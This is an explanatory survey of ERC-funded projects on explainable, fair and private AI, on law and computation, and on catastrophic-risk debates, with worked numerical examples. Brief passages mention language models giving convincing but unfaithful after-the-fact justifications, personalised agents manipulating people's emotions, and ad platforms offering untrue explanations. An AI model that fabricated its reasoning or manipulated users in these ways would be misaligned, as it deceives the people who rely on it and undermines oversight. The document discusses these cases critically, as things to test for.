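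The bank's algorithm was a black box, meaning that people could see its inputs and outputs but not the reasons for its decisions. XAI's main tool, LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explainer), needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any classifier. The boundary between "yes" and "no" may be very complicated overall, but near one applicant it is often simple enough for a small decision tree to imitate.

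Suppose a bank's software refuses someone with an income of €24,000, debts of €9,000 and two years in their job. LORE then goes through five steps:

1. A genetic algorithm invents, say, 1,000 similar applicants. It starts from copies of the real one, changes and recombines their details at random, and keeps those that stay close to the original. It looks for applicants on both sides of the boundary.
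2. The black box decides on each invented applicant.
3. LORE trains a decision tree on those decisions.
4. The real applicant's path through the tree gives the factual rule. Here it might be: debts above €6,000 and income of €30,000 or less lead to refusal.
5. LORE searches the other branches for the acceptance that needs the fewest changes. One branch accepts people with debts of €6,000 or less. Another accepts people with larger debts if they earn over €30,000 and have been in their job for more than three years. The first needs one change and the second needs two, so the counterfactual is: with debts of €6,000 or less, the bank would have accepted.

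The method can also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

A tree that agrees with the black box on 960 of the 1,000 invented applicants has a fidelity of 96%. It is wrong on the other 40, and it could also be wrong about the change it recommends. The applicant would then pay off €3,000 and the bank would still refuse. Running the changed application through the black box first would catch this error.

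Random changes work for incomes and debts but produce noise when applied to the pixels of an X-ray. For images and time series, XAI therefore used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data to a few numbers and rebuilds it. Varying the compressed version gives realistic examples to compare. The tool DoctorXAI creates plausible variations of medical histories using an ontology, a structured vocabulary of medical terms. Another tool, GLocalX, merges many local rules into a general description of the black box.

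The project's last tool, ILLUME, instead starts with one model of the whole black box and uses it to explain single cases. CORDIS lists a Proof of Concept Grant, which helps grantees develop earlier results, for trying ILLUME in pharmacology and cancer research.

XAI also ran a trust study with more than 200 health professionals, according to CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*. The study used the Judge-Advisor System, in which people make an estimate, see advice and then revise the estimate. If a nurse estimates a patient's risk at 20% and changes it to 40% after the system advises 60%, the advice has a weight of one half. Researchers can compare the weights of advice given with and without an explanation.

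Giving more weight to an AI system's advice helps only if the advice is right. If the system misjudges a patient's risk, an explanation that persuades a nurse to accept its estimate makes the nurse's judgement worse. Giannotti's project set "calibrated trust" as its goal, meaning trust that fits what the system can and can't do. Testing for this requires giving people both good and bad advice.

### Decisions as arguments

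LORE gives the applicant a fixed explanation that they cannot argue with. Toni's ADIX project aimed for explanations that people can question step by step, with the system revising its output in response. The project's abstract, in CORDIS's *A radical re-thinking of explainable AI*, calls most existing explanations "shallow, static".

The method is computational argumentation, which represents a decision as a network of claims that support or attack one another. For example, a system might assess the claim "this patient needs a scan", which starts with a strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system recommends the scan if the claim's final strength is above 0.5. "The blood test is abnormal" supports the claim with strength 0.8, and "a scan last month was clear" attacks it with strength 0.6.

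One common rule takes the difference between support and attack, here 0.2, and moves the claim's strength that fraction of the way towards 1. This gives 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the system recommends a scan. A doctor then objects that the laboratory mixed up some samples that day, and gives this objection a strength of 0.5. The objection attacks the blood test, whose strength falls to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The attack on the scan is now stronger than the support by 0.2, so the claim's strength moves towards 0 and ends at 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The system withdraws its recommendation, and the doctor can see which objection changed it.

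*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Toni's group, argues that most AI research neglects people's need to challenge a system's decisions, although guidelines and regulation call for systems that allow such challenges.

In the scan example somebody wrote the arguments down, but they are hard to get from a neural network, which contains only numbers. Before ADIX began, *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to derive arguments from the inner workings of several kinds of network. If the derived arguments misdescribe the network, a doctor can refute them without changing how the network reaches its output. ADIX therefore also planned "argumentative wrappers", built from people's feedback, to correct the output itself.

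Brogan reported in *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible* that Toni expects transparency to make users trust AI more and get more out of it. That is plausible for a good system, but transparency ought to reduce trust in a bad one.

### Is the explanation true?

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. Suppose nearly all the invented applicants with large debts also rent their homes. A decision tree that splits on renting would match the black box about as well as one that splits on debt, and both would seem sensible to a bank manager. A high fidelity score can't be used to tell whether the black box uses renting or debt.

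Augenstein's ExplainYourself project works on this problem in automatic fact-checking, where software reads a claim and evidence, then predicts whether the claim is true. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's internal reasoning. A common test is to delete what the explanation cites and see whether the prediction changes.

For example, a model gives a 90% probability that a claim is false, and its explanation cites sentence A. Without sentence A the probability is still 88%, but without sentence B, which the explanation never mentions, it falls to 45%. The explanation is unfaithful, even if sentence A does refute the claim. This test can mislead, because a text with a sentence missing may look unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to that. Deleting other sentences at random gives a baseline for comparison.

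According to CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust Automatic Fact Checking*, which covers the work up to February 2026, the project has developed its own measures of faithfulness. The project also found that language models struggle when the evidence contradicts what they learned in training. This happens with facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, or that people dispute. A model may then cite the document but base its answer on its training. The team has collected new datasets to test for such conflicts.

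Whether an explanation is useful needs to be tested separately from whether it is faithful, because a perfectly faithful account of a large network could be far too long to read. Augenstein's team studied what professional fact-checkers need. Fact-checkers already use a variety of AI tools, but the main thing they want and don't get is an explanation of the tools' reasoning and how certain each step is. To find out whether such explanations would also make fact-checkers more accurate, researchers would have to compare their verdicts with and without them.

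### Who bears the errors

Gummadi's project began from cases such as COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal is to reoffend. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* cites a study that found the program's accuracy differed greatly between social groups. A program can also treat two groups very differently even if it is equally accurate for both.

Take two groups of 100 people, with 50 in each who would reoffend. The program is right about 80 people in both groups.

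| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, and the program flags them | 50 | 30 |
| Would reoffend, but the program misses them | 0 | 20 |
| Would not reoffend, but the program flags them | 20 | 0 |
| Would not reoffend, and the program clears them | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 40% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the program flags, which is 20 out of 50 in group A. The false negative rate is the share of people who would reoffend but whom the program misses, which is 20 out of 50 in group B. The program makes no other errors in either group.

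Gummadi proposed fairness constraints as a remedy. A learning algorithm normally looks for the model with the fewest errors. With a constraint, it looks for the most accurate model that also meets a fairness condition, for instance that the two false positive rates differ by at most five percentage points. That model may be less accurate overall than one chosen without the constraint.

Equal error rates don't settle the matter either. Suppose both error rates are 20% in two groups of 100 people, but 50 people in the first group would reoffend and 20 in the second. In the first group the program flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right half the time. When groups reoffend at different rates, no program can equalise the two error rates and the reliability of a flag, apart from special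 cases such as a perfect program, so somebody has to choose which to equalise.

According to the CORDIS summary, the proposal set out ten principles of fairness covering outcomes, procedures and the information people receive. The project called a system fair if the participants perceived it as just. This is a sensible test of whether people will accept a system, but they may not be able to judge whether it is fair, because a person in one group who sees a single decision has no way of knowing the false positive rate.

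Audits can reveal problems that individual users cannot see. Gummadi's team audited the advertising systems of social media sites and found that they leaked private user data to advertisers and allowed discriminatory targeting of ads for jobs, housing and financial services. The sites' explanations of why a user saw an ad were incomplete or inaccurate, so commercial products can also give plausible but untrue explanations. According to CORDIS, the audits led directly to changes at some widely used platforms. Other studies looked at marketplaces such as Amazon, where recommendations that are fair to buyers can be unfair to sellers.

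Hovy's INTEGRATOR project studied similar problems in language technology, which works less well for dialect speakers, women and young people, among others. One experiment examined classifiers that give too much weight to words for identity groups. A filter trained on abusive posts may learn to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse and block harmless posts that contain it. Earlier remedies needed a list of such words in advance.

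INTEGRATOR's method uses attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words, instead of a list. Entropy measures how widely a word's attention is spread. It is 2 bits when attention is split evenly over four words, and about 0.24 bits when 97% goes to one word and 1% to each of the others. Training penalises low entropy, which pushes the model to use more of the context. CORDIS's *Incorporating Demographic Factors into Natural Language Processing Models* reports that the method significantly reduced the model's tendency to favour particular groups. The method also lists the words that most influence the model, which researchers can inspect.

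The HONEST test measures bias in text that models write. Researchers give a model the start of a sentence about a person and count how often it completes it with something hurtful. If that happens in 12 of 200 sentences about women and 5 of 200 about men, the rates are 6% and 2.5%.

Such figures go out of date quickly. Large language models arrived during the project and made one of its original goals, finding better ways to represent language for a model, "sadly obsolete" in the report's words. The HONEST test is easy to repeat on a new model, but a good score would cover only the kind of bias the test was designed to find. A current chatbot might complete every HONEST sentence politely and still give different career advice to women and men. The team also built a tool for adding demographic information to Twitter data, but Twitter then stopped providing new data.

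### Privacy and personalised news

The imPACT project brought together the computer scientists Backes, Druschel, Majumdar and Weikum. According to MPI-SWS, the institute where Druschel and Majumdar were directors, the four researchers wanted to protect internet users from eavesdropping and fraud without restricting trade. The project's full title lists privacy, accountability, compliance and trust. According to CORDIS, older security methods assume trusted infrastructure and clearly defined roles, but online identities are fluid and companies process data on platforms worldwide.

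CORDIS lists 85 publications for *imPACT*, on subjects ranging from the privacy of hidden profiles to the security advice that LGBTQ+ people in the United States receive. One of the project's systems, Groundhog, isolates requests to cloud services from each other, because one customer's data could otherwise remain in memory when the next customer's request arrives.

Two results on trust are closer to AI safety. *imPACT*, at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes a model that jointly assesses news articles, their sources and the users who rate them. These assessments depend on each other because a source earns trust by publishing credible articles and a user earns it by recognising them. A related model assesses statements in online health forums.

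The second is a counterfactual explanation for recommendations. While LORE changes facts about an applicant, imPACT's method looks for the smallest set of a user's past actions whose removal would have led the system to recommend something else. A film site might tell a user, "You would not have seen this recommendation if you had not rated these two thrillers." The site can check this by deleting the two ratings and running the recommender again. If the recommendation changes, the explanation is true of the recommender, though removing other sets of actions may also have changed the result.

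Another question is what news recommenders ought to recommend. Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology, combined legal analysis with reader surveys, reader focus groups and newsroom interviews. The team worked with the BBC, RTL Group, the Belgian broadcaster VRT, the German broadcaster ZDF, and the Dutch newspapers *de Volkskrant* and *Het Financieele Dagblad*. In CORDIS's *Algorithms are reshaping our newsreading habits. Should we worry?*, Helberger reports that people want better and more relevant news and are interested in diverse recommendations.

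Survey answers can differ from what people click on, so this finding doesn't show that a more diverse recommender would keep its readers, but it does count against the assumption that readers want only more of the same. Helberger accepts that publishers have legitimate reasons to hold readers' attention but considers these goals short-term and often driven by economic interests rather than society's needs.

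According to CORDIS, PersoNews also turned theories of democracy into measures of diversity and built a toolkit that media companies can use to check their recommendations. The choice of theory affects what counts as diverse. For example, ten stories about ten different sports are diverse by topic but contain no political disagreement. Helberger's later research on digital fairness had other funders and is not a result of this grant.

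### New grants on language models

The four newest projects all concern generative AI, and what their leaders have announced so far are plans.

In AlgoAlign, Bogunovic will look for efficient ways to align language models with people who want different things. Developers usually train a single reward model on everyone's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, argue that this reduces differing preferences to one majority compromise. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, a standard reward model scores the blunt answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a language model trained hard enough to maximise that score will be blunt with everyone.

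Training a separate model for each user would need far more ratings than most people will give, which is presumably why the project's title mentions efficiency. Pluralism may also have drawbacks. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected judgements in the United States and Germany and found trade-offs between safety, inclusivity and the model's behaviour. Neither of these two studies is part of AlgoAlign.

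Boenisch's Privacy4FMs deals with foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of unsorted data and then adapt to a task with a smaller dataset. These models can reproduce individual items from both datasets. CORDIS's *Privacy preservation throughout foundational model training* describes the plan to guarantee a limit on the combined leaks from the two stages.

The standard guarantee of this kind is differential privacy. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, typically to a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1 at each stage, the factor is about 2.7 for someone whose data appear in one stage. For someone whose data appear in both, the simplest calculation adds the two ε values, giving a factor of e^2, or about 7.4. Boenisch therefore wants to give different data points different levels of protection. CISPA's *Privacy4FMS*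 adds that the project will build auditing tools that link technical risks to data protection standards. An audit can prove that a model leaks data, but it may also miss a leak.

Dziedzic, also at CISPA, will study data provenance, the record of where data come from and how they have been used. idw's *ERC Starting Grant for Adam Dziedzic* (2026) announced the award on 12 November. The two CISPA projects may be in some tension, because the less a model's outputs reveal about any item in its training data, the harder it is for an outsider to show from those outputs that a developer used the item.

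Flek's LLMpathy project is about social intelligence. "Today's AI can imitate empathy, but it doesn't understand how it actually works," Flek says in the Lamarr Institute's *ERC Starting Grant for Lamarr-Chair Lucie Flek*. Flek plans to give language models a profile of a person that links traits, values, emotions and actions, and to train the models to use this profile to justify their answers. Those justifications will need the same faithfulness tests as Augenstein's fact checks, since a model could learn to produce a convincing psychological explanation after it has already reached its answer.

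Flek is concerned about unethical personalisation, such as advertising in which an AI puts emotional pressure on people. A model that can identify someone's fears well enough to comfort them could also exploit those fears. The project will therefore put personalised AI agents into simulated conflicts and negotiations, partly to measure how well they resist manipulation. Agents that resist manipulation by other agents may still be manipulated by a person, or may behave differently from the people they are meant to represent. The project's long-term psychological studies could provide the human data needed to check for these problems.

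## Legal, social and philosophical research, and the dispute over AI risk

Seven of the ERC grants below fund research on how AI affects law and society, or on how to make decisions about catastrophic risks. The last two fund computer science projects whose leaders have taken a public position on whether AI endangers humanity.

| Project | Principal investigator | Grant | Host institution | Dates | EU contribution |
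|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompuLaw | Giovanni Sartor | Advanced | University of Bologna | Nov 2019 to Oct 2024 (planned) | €2,273,550 |
| COHUBICOL | Mireille Hildebrandt | Advanced | Vrije Universiteit Brussel | Jan 2019 to Dec 2023 | €2,492,433 |
| ATLANTIS | Thibault Schrepel | Consolidator | Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | Award announced 2025 | Usual maximum €2 million |
| PREDICT | Elena Esposito | Advanced | Bielefeld University | Feb 2020 to Jan 2026 | €2,084,429 |
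| ALGOSOC (Algorithmic Societies) | Louise Amoore | Advanced | Durham University | 2020 to 2026 | Usual maximum €2.5 million |
| DATAJUSTICE (Global Data Justice) | Linnet Taylor | Starting | Tilburg University | Mar 2018 to Feb 2023 | €1,495,986 |
| UnPrEDICT | Nick Bostrom | Advanced | University of Oxford | Award announced 2015, to Mar 2021 | About €2 million |
| AMPLify | Toby Walsh | Advanced | Technische Universität Berlin | June 2016 to May 2021 (planned) | €2,499,681 |
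| AlgoRNN | Jürgen Schmidhuber | Advanced | Università della Svizzera italiana, Lugano | Oct 2017 to Mar 2024 | €2,500,000 |

AMPLify designed fair ways to share out things that arrive over time, such as donated food, kidneys for transplant and charging slots for electric cars. AlgoRNN tried to build neural networks with memory that learn whole algorithms, including better ways of learning.

Four of the sums come from pages on Opendata, web and dolomites, a site that copies CORDIS data: *Computable Law*, *Global data justice in the era of big data*, *Allocation Made PracticaL* and *Recurrent Neural Networks and Related Machines That Learn Algorithms*. The site marks AMPLify as "terminated", so the project may have ended early. More than half of CompuLaw's money went to the European University Institute near Florence, where Sartor also teaches. COHUBICOL's total includes €528,988 for Radboud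 University. A second Starting Grant, the Data Justice project led by Lina Dencik at Cardiff University, has the same acronym and years as DATAJUSTICE.

### Should law become code?

AI systems make so many decisions, so quickly, that people cannot monitor them all. Sartor concludes that law will no longer be able to control them if it only acts from outside. According to CORDIS's *Computable Law*, law must become "an internal component of computational processes", which means translating part of it into a form that software can apply.

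For example, under EU consumer law, someone who buys goods online may normally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days, but not if the goods are clearly personalised. A program can store this as a rule with an exception and record who has to prove what. If a customer returns a mug on day ten, the program concludes that the seller owes a refund. If the seller then shows that the customer's name is engraved on the mug, the program drops that conclusion. CompuLaw worked on logics for duties, burdens of proof and legal interpretation.

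The project also worked on Claudette, a tool predating the grant that uses machine learning to find unfair clauses in online contracts and privacy policies. *CLAUDETTE* (2018), by Marco Lippi, Przemysław Pałka, Sartor and colleagues, compared several learning methods and introduced a public web server running the system.

EU law calls a standard term unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance that harms the consumer. Claudette is trained on contracts that people have annotated, because no list of forbidden words can capture that test. *AI in search of unfairness* (2022) uses Claudette to map common types of clause, such as those that limit a company's liability or let it change the contract unilaterally.

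Suppose a contract has 200 sentences, 20 of them unfair, and the software flags 24, of which 16 are unfair. A lawyer who reads only the flagged sentences reads 24 instead of 200, but misses four unfair ones. This helps a consumer group that would otherwise have read none of them, but it can mislead someone who takes a clean result as legal advice.

Hildebrandt's project studies what people lose when law moves from text into software. COHUBICOL's *The Future of Legal Method* describes ambiguity and openness to interpretation as "not bugs but features" of law, because they let people dispute a decision. Suppose the customer had chosen the mug's colours from a menu of 40 combinations. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the mug was clearly personalised, but a programmer has to settle the question before anyone has argued it, and the answer then applies to every customer.

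COHUBICOL's *Goals and objectives* traces the problem to two assumptions. The first, behind coded rules, is that software can match a written norm exactly. The second, behind systems that learn from old judgments, is that future cases will resemble past ones. The project argues that if these assumptions replaced interpretation, people's ability to contest decisions would become an illusion. COHUBICOL calls this part of its work speculation, meaning careful reasoning from assumptions to consequences. It did not measure how often people lose a legal remedy because of software.

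Its most practical output is an online Typology of 30 legal technologies. For each system, Diver, McBride and colleagues recorded the makers' claims, checked whether public evidence supports them, and then considered the possible effect on law (*FAQs & methodology*, 2022). A court could ask the same questions before buying a product. The team does not keep the entries up to date. The Typology came out shortly before ChatGPT, but project members later applied the method to CoCounsel, a legal assistant based on generative AI.

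The two projects conflict less than their aims suggest. Claudette only flags clauses, and a court can still decide that a flagged clause is fair. Sartor's project involves translating law "partially", and Hildebrandt's allows for software that supports legal judgement. McBride and Diver's *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law* also treats the impact of code on law as a spectrum, starting with mild cases such as structured legal documents.

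Sartor's and Hildebrandt's views conflict where software enforces a rule before anyone can object. Sartor has the better case for self-driving cars, which need some version of traffic law in their software because they can't wait for a court. Hildebrandt's objection is strongest where a decision can wait, as in a welfare office. If the office's software stops a payment automatically, the claimant has to live without the money while appealing, so in practice the programmer's reading of the law prevails over the claimant's. A right to a human decision before the payment stops would meet much of this objection, but it would slow administration.

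Schrepel's ATLANTIS addresses a similar problem for competition authorities. According to myScience's *ERC Consolidator Grant for Thibault Schrepel*, these authorities need computational tools to observe digital markets but must use them within the law.

### Forecasts, thresholds and fieldwork

Esposito, a sociologist, studies what happens when institutions that depend on not knowing the future start to receive forecasts about individuals. CORDIS's *Algorithmic prediction in insurance, medicine and policing* states that "uncertainty about the future is also a resource".

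Insurance is the clearest case. Suppose ten of 100 drivers will each have an accident costing €5,000, and nobody knows which ten. Ignoring the insurer's costs, each driver pays €500. An algorithm then sorts them into 50 safer drivers, who will have two of the accidents, and 50 riskier ones, who will have eight. The fair premiums become €200 and €800. With perfect prediction, ten people would pay €5,000 each and the rest nothing, so insurance would no longer spread the cost of accidents.

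A forecast can also change what it predicts. Drivers who know that an app records hard braking may brake more gently, so data collected before they used the app no longer describe them. A police patrol sent to the site of a predicted burglary may prevent the burglary, making the forecast look like a false alarm.

PREDICT tested these ideas in field studies of personalised insurance, precision medicine and predictive policing. CORDIS's *The Future of Prediction* lists papers on whether tracking improves people's driving, on doctors who use algorithms to choose cancer treatments, and on how designers of police software decide what to predict. The insurance argument needs qualifying, because insurers charged young drivers more long before machine learning. Legislators can also forbid insurers to use certain data, so how much risk people share is partly a political choice.

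In a talk abstract titled *Elena Esposito* (AMSE), Esposito compares algorithmic prediction to divination because both try to say something precise instead of describing averages. But a score for one driver comes from data about many others, and Amoore starts from this dependence on other people's data.

A person's chance of getting credit or bail now depends on patterns that an algorithm found in the behaviour of strangers. Most research on AI ethics tries to limit the harm algorithms do. In CORDIS's *Understanding the consequences of machine learning algorithms for contemporary societies*, Amoore argues that algorithms also redefine what counts as harmful, good, bad or risky. For example, a border system might flag the most unusual 1% of travellers. Someone who buys a one-way ticket at the last minute may fall into that 1% this year. If many other people start doing the same, the same purchase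 stops being suspicious, even though no official has changed a rule.

The project compares areas that use similar algorithms but that researchers usually study separately, such as cancer treatment and security screening, or shopping recommendations and criminal justice scores. According to CORDIS's *Algorithmic Societies*, the team reads the computer science literature and studies places where organisations test and use the systems. It has added case studies on generative AI. Showing that an algorithm moved a threshold also requires a record of where officials set it before, which may be hard to get. In October 2025 Amoore opened a centre that continues this work (Durham University, *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms*, 2025).

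Taylor's project started from the view that the world urgently needs a common framework for governing data, and that this framework must serve social justice as well as economic needs. Her fieldwork covered places that European debates often leave out. Her team interviewed people in Kenya about biometric registration and mobile finance, followed policymakers and companies in Singapore, and observed how humanitarian organisations set standards for digital identity. The team also ran browser tests in more than 50 countries to see which trackers load on domestic websites.

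Fieldwork of this kind can reveal problems that a software audit would miss. For example, a refugee may need to be identifiable to a food programme but not to the police, when both use the same biometric database. However, evidence from two countries and one sector cannot show what people "worldwide" consider just. CORDIS's *Global data justice in the era of big data* is a weak guide to the conclusions because it covers the period to February 2023 but still describes the data analysis of 2020 and 2021 as current.

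### Replacing the precautionary principle

Bostrom's UnPrEDICT project dealt with technologies that might cause a catastrophe but have not yet done so. The usual guide in such cases is the precautionary principle, which in its common form holds that governments should take protective action without waiting for scientific certainty. CORDIS lists two reasons for supplementing or replacing it.

First, the research needed to resolve the uncertainty can be dangerous. For example, scientists can find out whether a virus could become more contagious by trying to make it more contagious. A precautionary rule then seems both to require the experiment and to forbid it.

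The other reason is moral uncertainty. Suppose a technology will do €1 trillion of damage in 200 years. Discounted at 1% a year, that damage is equivalent to about €137 billion today. At 3%, it is equivalent to about €2.7 billion. The choice of rate depends partly on what people owe to future generations, so better climate or engineering data would not settle it.

The project planned to combine voting theory with research on moral uncertainty. One way to do this is to treat moral views as voters and give each a weight equal to one's confidence in it. Suppose the options are to ban a technology, test it or release it:

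- A view with 40% of the weight prefers release, then testing, then a ban.
- A view with 35% prefers a ban, then testing, then release.
- A view with 25% prefers testing, then a ban, then release.

Testing beats release by 60 to 40 and a ban by 65 to 35, although only the view with the least weight ranks it first. Testing is the clear winner under this method, but the method ignores how bad each option is according to each view, and release would be extremely bad according to a view on which it could cause extinction.

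The project's best-known paper is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains one, and people cannot un-invent a technology once they have drawn it.

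Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home. If a million people could build one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63% a year. With 1,000 such people, it would be 0.1%. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps progressing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition, in which states can't reliably prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and people have very varied motives. He also considers technologies that tempt great powers to strike first, and ones that lead millions of people to do a little damage each.

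Bostrom examines remedies that include extremely effective policing, with near-universal surveillance, and stronger global governance. The main objection is that such powers could produce a permanent tyranny, which might be as bad as the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. He accepts this danger, but replies that the hypothesis gives one reason for these powers, to be weighed against others, and that this reason gets stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. That is a fair defence of the logic, but it doesn't give governments the two probabilities they would need, the chance of a black ball and the chance that the surveillance system falls into the wrong hands.

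In his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task and some helping to build others, rather than as the single agent with its own goals that people commonly picture. He argues that these services together could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any single system needing long-term goals. One objection is that customers want agents that can take over a whole job. Companies now sell general-purpose models that do this, which counts against part of Drexler's forecast, though users still mostly give these agents limited tasks.

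Another paper from the project, by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, put an upper limit on the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The argument does not work for AI because there is no similarly long record of humans surviving alongside it.

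The project delivered many papers but less of the decision guidance it promised. It planned to derive practical principles from case studies of geoengineering, biotechnology and machine intelligence. In its last report on CORDIS, information hazards (the risks of spreading true information) had replaced geoengineering. In that report, the project also promised a computer model of decisions about new technology, a policy framework and a conference. The CORDIS entry *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists 14 publications. Several concern AI and at least two concern biological risks, but none of the titles suggests the model or the complete framework. The list may be incomplete, and the report is partly out of date, since it covers the year to March 2021 but describes a mid-2020 workshop as upcoming.

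CORDIS gives the project's subtitle as "Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", while the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) uses "Ethical" instead of "Environmental". Both versions fit the acronym and refer to the same grant.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, three years after the grant ended. It blamed growing administrative conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020. Bostrom left the university and now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

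### What the grantees say about AI risk

Bostrom still takes the risk of extinction seriously but has become more worried about waiting too long. In an early 2026 working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive will die without it. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then building it raises their expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

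The calculation deliberately counts only people already alive. Including future generations could reverse the result, since a short delay would affect them little but extinction would prevent them from existing. Obligations to future generations were one of UnPrEDICT's examples of an ethical question that can decide the outcome. On governance, Bostrom proposed in 2025 that private companies develop advanced AI under government regulation, with shares open to investors around the world, as an alternative to a secret national project.

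Schmidhuber is the most relaxed of the four. He told *The Guardian* in May 2023, during his grant, that nobody can stop AI because countries and companies have competing goals. He also said that most research aims to make lives longer and easier, and that people can use the same tools against those who misuse them. He was more worried about nuclear bombs. Competition does make AI hard to stop, but this is no evidence that AI is safe. Equal access to tools also does not guarantee an equal contest, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Schmidhuber has led an AI programme at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia since 2021.

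Walsh doubts that AI will improve itself in a runaway process. His paper "The Singularity May Never Be Near", which CORDIS's *Allocation Made PracticaL* lists among AMPLify's publications from 2017, argues that each improvement may be harder to find than the last and that some problems remain hard however intelligent the solver is. The paper argues against certainty about such a process and does not rule out machines that surpass people. AI's progress since 2017 has made this argument less reassuring, and a system can be dangerous without improving itself indefinitely.

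Wooldridge fears a disaster well short of extinction. In February 2026, more than seven years after RACE ended, he told *The Guardian* that commercial pressure to release poorly tested AI could lead to an accident that destroys public confidence in it, as the Hindenburg fire destroyed confidence in airships. His examples included a faulty update to self-driving cars and a cyberattack that grounds airlines. He also objects to chatbots that sound human and confident even when they are wrong. In his 2020 book *The Road to Conscious Machines*, he compared a general law on AI to a law on the use of mathematics, and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

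Sartor, Hildebrandt, Taylor, Amoore and Esposito have concentrated on harms that are already possible. Their statements here all date from their grants, and none forecasts whether AI will cause extinction. Sartor's project warns of manipulation, discrimination and people being "outsmarted, cheated, and possibly harmed". Hildebrandt (2023), speaking at the EU's Court of Justice, called for studying how legal technologies might disrupt the force of contracts and judgments before courts rely on these technologies. Taylor's concern, as described in *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), is fairness in how data make people visible or invisible. Amoore wants ethics to go beyond regulating models' outputs and examine how the models work. *The Future of Prediction*, Bielefeld University's announcement of a May 2024 workshop that Esposito co-organised, calls the debate over generative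 AI "often alarmed".

Walsh has also campaigned against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. He helped organise an open letter from AI researchers in 2015, before his ERC grant, and released another from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 2017. He argues that such weapons would let a few people do what once took an army, and would soon become cheap enough for terrorists. Opponents of a ban reply that machines might make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, and that a ban would be hard to verify because legal and illegal drones may differ only in their software.

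Governments have held formal expert talks on autonomous weapons since 2017 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks require consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, but such resolutions don't bind states. The expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to report on the elements of a possible agreement. A new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so no protocol banning these weapons can be in force at the end of 2026, whatever the conference decided.
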